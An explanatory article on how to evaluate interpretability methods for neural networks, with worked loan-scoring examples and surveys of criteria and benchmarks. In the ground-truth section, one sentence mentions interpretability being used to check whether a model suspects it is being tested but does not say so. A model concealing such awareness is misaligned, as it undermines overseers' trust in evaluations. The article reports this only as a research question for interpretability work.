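# Evaluating interpretability methods for neural networks: criteria, reference models and the validation of benchmarks

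## What is being evaluated, and why the right answer is usually unknown

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers used in those steps. People design the procedure, but they do not write the rules the network learns, which are stored in millions or billions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Interpretability research tries to find out what networks learn and why they behave as they do. An interpretability method produces an explanation, which is a human-readable account of what a network computes or why it gave a particular output. Evaluating a method means asking whether its explanations are correct and whether they are useful.

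People want explanations mainly where they cannot test everything that matters. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) attributes this need to gaps in how people specify a problem. For example, a lender who wants a fair loan model may be unable to list and test for every form of unfairness, so the lender asks how the model reaches its decisions. A wrong explanation is dangerous here because the lender has no other check.

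### Inside a network, and five kinds of explanation

A network that scores loan applications takes in numbers that describe an applicant, such as income, missed payments and card balance. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score for the risk of default. The weights and a few added constants are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, while the activations differ from one applicant to the next. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it. Language models work on the same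 principle, with pieces of text as inputs and a prediction of the next piece as output.

Two common kinds of explanation describe how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. A feature attribution scores each input by its importance to one output. For a rejected loan applicant, missed payments might score highest and income second highest. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate the network's outputs, which an analyst studies in place of the network. For example, the analyst could train a short decision tree on the loan network's decisions.

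Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "recent missed payment". A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard case involving attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Heads in an early layer record which token came before each token, and later heads use this information to continue a sequence that has already appeared once.

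The newest kind of interpretation describes the parameters themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces matter for any one input. They then edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Cao and colleagues applied a related decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, which has roughly eight billion parameters.

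### One loan decision, two explanations

Suppose a loan model so simple that anyone can read it:

risk score = 2 × missed payments + 0 × card balance

Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, so an average applicant scores 0. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both inputs and scores 2. In the lender's data, the two inputs follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. How much did each input contribute to that applicant's score?

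A popular answer uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players. The inputs become known one at a time, the method records how much the expected score changes at each step, and it averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all orders, S is the set of inputs already known when input i arrives, and v(S) is the expected score given S. The formula does not specify what to assume about inputs that are still unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two choices. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with values from other applicants, whatever the known inputs are. The observational version infers them from the known inputs. For example, if an applicant's card balance is one standard deviation above average, their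 missed payments are expected to be 0.8 standard deviations above average, so their expected score is 1.6.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score, only missed payments known | 2 | 2 |
| Expected score, only card balance known | 0 | 1.6 |
| Expected score, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to missed payments | 2 | 1.2 |
| Credit to card balance | 0 | 0.8 |

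Both explanations add up to the score of 2, and both are reasonable. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the interventional one, because paying off the card would not change the score. An auditor who suspects that a model uses proxies for an excluded attribute may learn more from the observational one, which gives credit to unused inputs if they are correlated with inputs the model does use.

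Chen and colleagues found the same split in larger cases. Using a model that predicted loan defaults from LendingClub data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the inputs by interventional values than by observational values. In a medical dataset with a simulated drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

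We know exactly how the small loan model works, so the disagreement must come from the question being asked. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, extend this point to every attribution method. Each method defines importance through choices that its users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent and which reference input replaces it. These choices have a large effect in practice. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. By Sarpong and Commey's account, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Practitioners seemed to have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

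### No label records the reason

Testing the loan model's predictions is routine. The lender holds back some past applications, runs the model on them and counts how often the prediction matches what the borrower did. This works because the data contain the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Testing an explanation the same way would require another column stating why the network gave each applicant that score, and nobody can fill it in. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, concludes that only simulated data can supply something resembling a ground truth.

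Expert annotations are not a reliable reference for scoring explanations, because the features that produce the label in the world may differ from the features the model uses, a distinction Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Suppose a radiologist outlines the tumour in each scan, and an explanation scores well if it highlights the outlined area. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes a cancer detector that relies on an irrelevant artefact in the scan while the explanation highlights plausible tissue, so the clinician trusts the prediction for a bad reason. Scoring against the radiologist's outline would reward that explanation. People can also wrongly reject a faithful explanation because it looks odd. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*,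 a person looking at an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed.

One way to test how much a model relies on an input is to remove that input and measure the change in the output. With natural data, something has to take the removed input's place, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that the replacement may create an artefact or an input unlike any in the training data. The measured change is then partly due to the replacement.

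Researchers also disagree about whether a right answer exists. According to *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, several explanations can fit a model's behaviour equally well when inputs are correlated, and at most one of them matches its true reasoning. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) holds that a single true internal reason generally does not exist. The loan example narrows this disagreement. "Why did this applicant score 2?" has no unique answer, but "Would the score fall if only the card balance fell?" does, and the answer is no. A ground truth can exist once the question is specified, although we may still be unable to determine it for a large network.

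The right answer is unavailable in the cases that matter most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that Anthropic's published safety documents for its models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on questions with no available ground truth, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The paper instead tests on questions of the same form whose answers can be checked by experiment, in this case by changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Since anyone could run the experiment instead, good performance on such a test is useful only as evidence about cases where no experiment is possible, and that inference needs its own support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a wider supply of networks with known explanations among the field's unmet needs.

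### Criteria, metrics, benchmarks and validation

A criterion is a property that an explanation should have. One example is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks. A metric is a formula that scores an explanation on a criterion. For the loan network, one faithfulness metric is how far the score moves after replacing the three top-ranked inputs with their averages. For labelled features, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines the evaluation as a function that takes a network, a dataset and a text description and returns one number. A benchmark fixes the models, data and metrics so that different methods can be compared on the same test.

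One criterion can have many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on metrics that need no human participants and sorted them into 41 groups under seven criteria. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations of attribution methods have reached incompatible conclusions about which is the most faithful, so the choice of metric matters. Benchmarks therefore need validation, meaning evidence that their scores track the quality they are meant to measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review several studies that checked widely used metrics in this way, and all of them found many to be unreliable or unstable. They attribute this to the lack of ground truth, without which a metric can only measure the internal properties of explanations.

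### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts carry out the real task, such as radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. This measures the benefit directly but requires expert time, a working application and a careful design.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the design matters. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases, 500 in each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with a model's risk score, or the data and score with an explanation. The explanation came from one of three attribution methods or was deliberately random or irrelevant. Wrong decisions cost 8.9% of the possible revenue with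 the data and score, 9.7% to 11.6% when a real explanation was added, and 9.0% when a random one was added, but chance could account for these differences. The analysts took about 51 seconds per decision with the data and score, and 58 to 67 seconds with a real explanation. Yet they reported being certain 36% of the time with one of the methods, against 24% without any explanation.

An earlier study with the same analysts concluded that explanations improved accuracy. However, it used an artificial mix of purchases, half of them fraudulent, when the true rate was 15%, and it counted every error as equally costly. The newer result does not rule out a small benefit, because the study had only three analysts and they saw the random explanations last, when they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether.

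Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Such studies cost less, allow larger samples and let the researcher control conditions such as time pressure. But success in them doesn't guarantee success on the real task. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which how well people predicted a model's output using explanations did not indicate how well explanations helped them on a real task.

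Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula instead of testing them on people. For example, if people are known to understand short decision trees, a tree's depth can serve as a measure of its clarity. This method mostly requires computing time, so a researcher can score thousands of explanations, but the scores are meaningful only if the formula is a good proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend it chiefly where experiments with people have already supported the formula.

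Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found only 128 that did among 18,254, or 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

Which of the three levels is best depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An expert study can show whether an explanation helps fraud analysts catch fraud, but the analysts cannot see inside the model, so their success or failure does not establish whether the explanation is faithful. Applying a formula to a model with a known answer is a better test of faithfulness, though it does not show whether the explanation is useful.

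### The order of work

An evaluation starts with a claim specific enough to be false. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) treats an explanation as a hypothesis that predicts the model's outputs, using the example of a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. If the classifier recognises the animal, it should still answer "cow" when the cow stands in a desert. If its answer depends on the background instead, "it tells meadows from deserts" is the better explanation. The claim also needs a scope, because explaining why one loan was rejected requires different evidence from explaining the general pattern of a lender's decisions.

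Evaluators first choose criteria based on the claim and how someone intends to use it. They then choose a reference that shows what a right or a worthless answer looks like. The reference for a right answer can be a linear regression, whose coefficients give the effect of each input, or a network trained to have a known behaviour. The reference for a worthless answer can be a random control, such as a meaningless explanation, whose score a method must beat. Evaluators run the test only after these choices. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating it with different random seeds and settings, and reporting failures and unfavourable metrics along with the other results.

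Their protocol ends with the report, but we can also check the benchmark itself, as the small loan model shows. The claim is about which inputs the model uses, so the correct attribution is 2 for missed payments and 0 for card balance. We can use the benchmark to score this attribution and a set of others with random numbers. If the correct attribution does not score clearly better than the random ones, the benchmark's scores are no reason to prefer one method to another.

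## Deciding what an interpretability method must deliver

Evaluators have no agreed list of criteria. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) reports on a survey of papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Most of the accepted papers about explanation proposed new methods, and very few dealt with definitions or evaluation. Proposed criteria also serve different needs. Some describe a model that people can follow directly, while others describe a good explanation of a model too opaque for that.

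### Transparent models

People often call linear regressions and decision trees transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three properties behind that word.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The two-input loan model easily meets this standard, but a linear model with ten thousand inputs does not, although each step is only a multiplication. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Simulatability also depends on whether someone wants to follow one prediction or the whole model. If a decision tree uses ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant, the whole tree can contain 1,023 questions.

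Decomposability requires an intuitive meaning for each input, parameter and calculation. In the loan model, the parameter 2 is the rise in the risk score when missed payments rise by one standard deviation. The demand that every parameter should mean something comes from this property, as does the question of direct readability, which is whether people can understand a network's parameters as they stand. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, because nobody can say what a weight on "variable 17" means. Lipton warns that even a weight that looks meaningful can change with the choice of inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. One possible reason is that people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so without those inputs vaccination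 stands in for being at risk.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on new data. Deep networks lack this transparency, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

Lipton points out that people have none of these properties, yet their explanations of their own decisions can be informative. The same may be true of neural networks. But an explanation of an opaque model needs its own criteria, because readers cannot check it by tracing the model's computation.

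### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness and plausibility are the criteria that evaluators most need to distinguish. A model that Lipton discusses shows how they can differ. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that this model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died.

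Suppose a doctor asks why a patient with asthma received a low score. "Because of the asthma" is a faithful explanation, but it contradicts what the doctor knows about lungs. "Because the patient is young" sounds sensible, but it is unfaithful if age made little difference to the score. Only the faithful explanation would help the hospital see the danger of using this model to decide who needs urgent care. Patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

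An explanation is unfaithful if the model does not behave as the explanation implies. For example, if changing the record from "asthma" to "no asthma" leaves the predicted risk the same, the explanation was wrong about what the model relied on. An explanation is implausible if people who know the subject find it unconvincing. Dembinsky and colleagues, citing Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) among others, note that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

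In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) list ten requirements for an interpretability method and distinguish faithfulness from correctness. An interpretation is faithful if it tracks what the network does when someone intervenes on it, and correct if its structure matches the structure of the data. They tested faithfulness on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a method that computes how strongly each neuron counts for or against each digit. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this stopped the network from predicting the digit in every case. This is weak evidence, because a large push can spoil a prediction even if the interpretation is wrong. Changing the prediction to a chosen digit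 is much harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

### Axioms for feature attribution

A feature attribution is only a list of numbers, so the claim it makes about the model is not obvious. Some researchers have tried to fix its meaning with axioms, which are conditions that every attribution must satisfy. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan took this approach in 2017 when they introduced Integrated Gradients, now one of the standard methods. Three conditions are central:

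- Completeness: the credits of all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its output for the reference input.
- Sensitivity: if the example and the reference input differ in only one input and the outputs differ, that input receives some credit. A companion condition gives zero credit to any input that never affects the output.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, even if their parameters differ.

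A small function is enough to check them. Suppose a lender's model stops counting missed payments after two:

risk score = min(m, 2) + d

Here m is the number of missed payments and d is a measure of debt. The applicant has m = 4 and d = 1, which gives a score of 3. The reference input, m = 0 and d = 0, gives a score of 0.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each input changes very slightly. For this applicant, the gradient is 0 for missed payments, because the score no longer rises with additional missed payments, and 1 for debt. These credits add up to 1 instead of 3, so the gradient fails completeness. It also fails sensitivity, because it gives missed payments no credit even though the applicant scores 3 and a reference input of m = 0 and d = 1, which differs only in missed payments, scores 1.

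Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a straight path from the reference input x′ to the example x, then multiplies by the distance that input j has moved:

creditⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score rises by 1 for each missed payment on the first half of the path, from m = 0 to m = 2, and stays constant on the second half. The average rate is 0.5, and multiplying it by the 4 missed payments gives them a credit of 2. Debt receives 1. The credits add up to 3, as completeness requires. Missed payments still receive 2 when the reference input has the same debt as the applicant, as sensitivity requires.

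To check implementation invariance, we can write the same function in two ways. A network could compute min(m, 2) as m − max(0, m − 2) or as 2 − max(0, 2 − m). The outputs are identical for every m, so Integrated Gradients gives the same credits in both cases. A cruder method that adds up the absolute weights attached to each input fails the axiom, because it would score missed payments at 2 in the first version, which uses m twice, and at 1 in the second.

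Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for methods that answer questions about a model's behaviour, but the wrong one for methods meant to describe its circuits or parameters. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and a good description of the mechanism should show the difference.

### An impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients gave missed payments a credit of 2, although one more or one fewer missed payment would not change this applicant's score. The credit correctly describes the difference between the applicant and someone with no missed payments, but not what would happen if the applicant's record changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this limitation applies to every method that satisfies the axioms of completeness and linearity.

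Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input. It requires the credit for an input to depend only on that input's own function. Together, the two axioms require that credit to equal the function's value for the example minus its value for the reference input, so nothing else about the function matters. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both axioms. The table shows four functions that could describe the effect of missed payments on the score.

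| Effect of missed payments | Value at m = 4 | Value at m = 0 | Credit | Change in score with one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(m, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| m / 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.5 |
| min(m, 6 − m) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| max(2 − m, m / 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | +0.5 |

Three of the functions receive the same credit, but one more missed payment leaves the score unchanged in one, raises it in another and lowers it in the third. Two of the functions, m / 2 and max(2 − m, m / 2), are identical near m = 4 but receive different credits.

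The theorem generalises the table. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the example, such as rising or falling with missed payments. Let p be the user's chance of being right when the model rises, and q the chance of being right when it falls, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Flipping a coin and ignoring the attribution gives p = q = 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The proof requires some reference data outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. The proof does not use sensitivity or implementation invariance, so requiring them as well does not help.

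This affects two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, in which a rejected applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower an input. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a model may react to. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome. The last row of the table shows why this inference is unsafe.

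Because p and q describe the worst case, the theorem alone does not show that attributions usually mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of random curves, they proved that the sign of the credit disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found the true answers by varying one input at a time, by up to 10% of its range up or down. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at recourse and at finding spurious features. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data but were also close to guessing on images.

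There are three ways around the result. If the model is known to be linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the credit by the distance from the reference input gives the slope. If the user cares only about very small changes, the gradient is reliable. Otherwise the user can query the model repeatedly. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 missed payments, our applicant would score 3, 3, 2 and 1, so four queries show that the score starts to fall only when three of the four missed payments are removed. The number of queries grows quickly when several inputs change together, since ten values for each of six inputs make a million combinations.

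The theorem does not apply to the observational Shapley values from the earlier loan example, because they are complete but not linear. They can still mislead an applicant, since they assign credit to inputs the model does not use.

### Three recent lists of criteria

Researchers have also proposed lists that cover more than attributions. Barez and colleagues offer five dimensions for methods that study the inside of a network. The examples of failure in the table are illustrations.

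| Dimension | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Importance scores match the measured effects of changing the components | Replacing the top-scoring component leaves the output unchanged |
| Completeness | The identified components account for most of the behaviour | A circuit matters for only a third of the relevant prompts |
| Stability | Findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase | A second SAE trained on the same data finds different features |
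| Causal validity | The components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Removing them damages unrelated behaviours just as much |
| Human interpretability | People can understand and use the explanation | People predict the model no better with the explanation than without it |

The completeness dimension differs from the axiom of the same name. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom on every model because of how it calculates credits, whereas the dimension has to be measured. One measure is the share of prompts on which changing the identified components moves the output by more than a chosen threshold. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources in large studies.

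*Aligned explanations in neural networks* proposes four criteria for attributions and illustrates them with a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. An explanation is meaningful if it highlights the cat and leaves out the litter box. It is aligned if the model builds its prediction directly from the attributions, as a linear regression does from its weighted inputs. It is robust if it stays the same when the litter box is removed, and sufficient if the model still predicts "cat" from the highlighted pixels alone.

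An experiment in the paper shows that an explanation can be aligned without being meaningful. The networks had to detect triangles in simple images. Each network produced a coefficient for every pixel, multiplied it by the pixel's value and summed the results, so the coefficients were aligned by construction. One version predicted accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles barely better than chance. They showed exactly how the network computed the final sum, but did not reveal what it had recognised.

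The paper presents all four criteria as parts of faithfulness, but scores on some of them also depend on how good the model is. Meaningfulness has the same weakness as scoring against a radiologist's outline. If a network recognises cats by their litter boxes, an explanation that faithfully highlights the litter box fails on meaningfulness, and probably on robustness too. To compare methods, an evaluator should use such criteria only with models known to rely on the right pixels. Otherwise, a good method will score badly because of the model's faults.

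*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) applies general scientific standards to interpretability. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under changed conditions. It is predictive if it specifies how the model will behave in untested situations.

Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that promotes the masculine form could then represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "man", which would not. Both readings fit the training data equally well, but testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor can decide between them, because they predict different results.

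Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods: SAEs; concept bottleneck models, which must base their output on concepts that experts have named; attention-based explanations, which use the weight a model gives to each part of a text; and probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property in a network's activations.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
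| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the paper supports some of them with evidence. For SAEs, it cites a feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers found in chat-formatted text but which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Experts can test a concept bottleneck model by correcting a concept and watching the output, and such corrections improved results on knee X-rays. However, the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks.

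Each list includes some form of stability, but the tests differ. Barez and colleagues repeat the analysis with new seeds and paraphrases, *Aligned explanations in neural networks* removes the background of an image, and Lee and colleagues ask for the same finding on new kinds of data. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so an evaluation that reports "stability" should specify which change left the explanation intact.

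### When criteria conflict

Barez and colleagues want a strong method to do well on all five dimensions, but improving an explanation on one criterion can make it worse on another. If a network bases its decision equally on 40 inputs, a readable list of five leaves out 35 of them. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a heatmap that highlights the whole image, which omits nothing the model used but is useless to a reader.

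Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. In the model that stops counting after two missed payments, another missed payment adds 1 to the score of an applicant who already has one, but nothing to the score of an applicant who has two. The applicants are similar, but faithful explanations of what another missed payment would do must differ, so a metric that rewards similar explanations for similar inputs would penalise them. The same metric would give a perfect score to a method that names the same concept for every input, which is another of the useless explanations that Dembinsky and colleagues describe. Stability is therefore informative only alongside a test that the explanation changes when the model's behaviour does.

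Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order of priority: faithfulness, then stability, then brevity and plausibility, and finally speed and breadth of application. They add that the order depends on the setting. The following examples show how much the purpose can change it.

| Purpose | Most important criterion | What the user can give up |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant wants a different decision | Correct answers about changes the applicant could make | An account of the whole score |
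| An auditor looks for proxies for an excluded attribute | Completeness, since one missed proxy could hide the problem | Brevity |
| An engineer wants to remove a fault from a network | Causal validity, including few side effects | Plausibility to non-experts |
| A developer wants warning of failures on new kinds of input | Correct predictions about untested cases | An exact account of past outputs |

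Lipton considers what an explanation would need if people had a legal right to contest automated decisions. It would have to present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and give people a way to challenge them. A plausible summary would not be enough, because it might make no definite claim for people to dispute.

Faithfulness doesn't always have to come first. Lipton describes a diagnostic model that supports its answer by showing the doctor similar past cases. These may help the doctor even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. The right test is then whether diagnoses improve, but the software should not present the cases as the model's reasons.

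## Using simple statistical models as the reference point

People who want an interpretable network often take a simpler model as their standard. For tabular data, this is usually linear regression, logistic regression, an additive model or a small decision tree. The parameters or rules of such a model are the model itself, so a reader who understands them needs no separate explanation.

### What a reader gets from each model

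Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results:

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The coefficient β₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. This change is the same for every applicant. The coefficients describe the model completely, so *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) gives them the highest possible rating as evidence about a model.

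Logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the probability p that a borrower defaults. Its weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

One more unit of x₁ adds β₁ to the log odds, so it multiplies the odds by exp(β₁). Suppose the coefficient for missed payments is 0.7. Since exp(0.7) is about 2.01, each additional missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default if the other inputs stay fixed. In the example that Molnar's textbook gives in the chapter *Logistic Regression*, odds of 2 become odds of 4. The effect on the probability depends on where the applicant starts:

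| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after one more missed payment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 9.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.01 | 66.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 18.1 | 94.8% |

A reader who takes 0.7 to mean "doubles the risk" is nearly right about the first applicant and badly wrong about the last.

An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so the effect of an input can level off or change direction. The earlier loan model, min(m, 2) + d, is an example because it stops counting missed payments after two. The reader studies one curve per input instead of one number. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes an extension that adds terms for pairs of inputs, which an analyst can draw as heat maps. The earlier pneumonia model was of this kind, so its readers could see the misleading effect of asthma.

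A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the applicant missed more than two payments?" and "Is the applicant's debt more than half of their income?". The reader can follow one applicant's path to the prediction and see which answers would have led to a different prediction.

With a simple statistical model, a reader can work out how changing the inputs will affect the prediction, then run the model to confirm it. A reader can usually learn less from an explanation of a neural network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular attribution methods cannot even reliably show whether raising an input would raise the network's score.

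### When a coefficient means what it seems to mean

The simple reading of a coefficient depends on four conditions:

- The reader knows what the input measures.
- The reader knows its units. A coefficient of 0.02 per thousand dollars of income is the same as 0.00002 per dollar. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) lists the belief that larger weights mean larger effects among the usual arguments for linear models, but the belief is only safe if the inputs share a common scale.
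- The model has few enough terms for the reader to consider them together.
- No input is nearly a copy of another, because then one cannot realistically change while the other stays fixed.

An example shows why near copies cause trouble. Suppose a lender records each applicant's card balance, L, and also buys the same figure from a credit bureau, B. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and they never differ by more than 0.01. Three models could fit the lender's data about equally well:

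| Risk score | Applicant with L = 1.00, B = 1.01 | Applicant with L = −0.50, B = −0.51 | Apparent effect of the bureau's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L + B | 2.01 | −1.01 | Raises risk |
| 2L | 2.00 | −1.00 | None |
| 10L − 8B | 1.92 | −0.92 | Greatly lowers risk |

The scores never differ by more than 0.09, but the coefficients assign different effects to each input in each of the three rows. A slightly different sample of applicants could move the fitted coefficients from one row to another. Each coefficient correctly describes its own model. In the last row, raising only the bureau's figure by one unit would lower the score by 8, but no applicant has such a pair of figures. A reader can safely interpret the sum of the two coefficients, which is 2 in every row and gives the effect of raising both figures by one unit. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that this problem,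 called collinearity, can undermine the interpretation of linear models. Here the lender could drop one of the inputs, but the choice is harder when two correlated inputs measure different things.

Even a coefficient that meets all four conditions describes the model rather than the world. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. An input unrelated to the outcome can also get a large coefficient if it corrects for noise in another input, in which case statisticians call it a suppressor variable.

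### Are linear models interpretable?

As described earlier, Lipton objects that a large linear model, or one with heavily processed inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact network. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* considers it risky to treat linear models as a "gold standard" of interpretability. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) describes obstacles to explaining linear regression models in real applications. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, a linear model's coefficients are faithful, but a model that a practitioner finds easy to understand can be almost a black box to a non-expert.

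Defenders reply that only some linear models should serve as the reference. Marcinkevičs and Vogt accept Lipton's point about models with many inputs, but hold that a sparse linear model, which uses only a few, is comprehensible and easy to visualise. Rudin and colleagues go further in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), defining an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen for its domain, such as using few inputs or never letting the prediction fall as a certain input rises. A lender who required that a higher balance never lower the risk score would rule out the model 10L − 8B.

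*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) describes sparsity as only one aspect of interpretability and cites an observation that shorter decision trees are often unnatural and unintuitive, even when they are more accurate than experts. Its models therefore also restrict the coefficients to small whole numbers, so that a doctor can add up points by hand. Constraints can also reduce accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes the main challenge as finding a model simple enough for its audience but sophisticated enough to fit the data.

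The objection and the reply are compatible. On both views, readability depends on the particular model, its inputs and its readers, so knowing that a model is linear is very little help in judging how readable it is. An evaluator who compares a network explanation with "a linear model" should therefore report how many terms the model has, what its inputs mean and how strongly they are correlated. Experiments are needed to determine whether people understand such models better.

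### Comparing accuracy and readability

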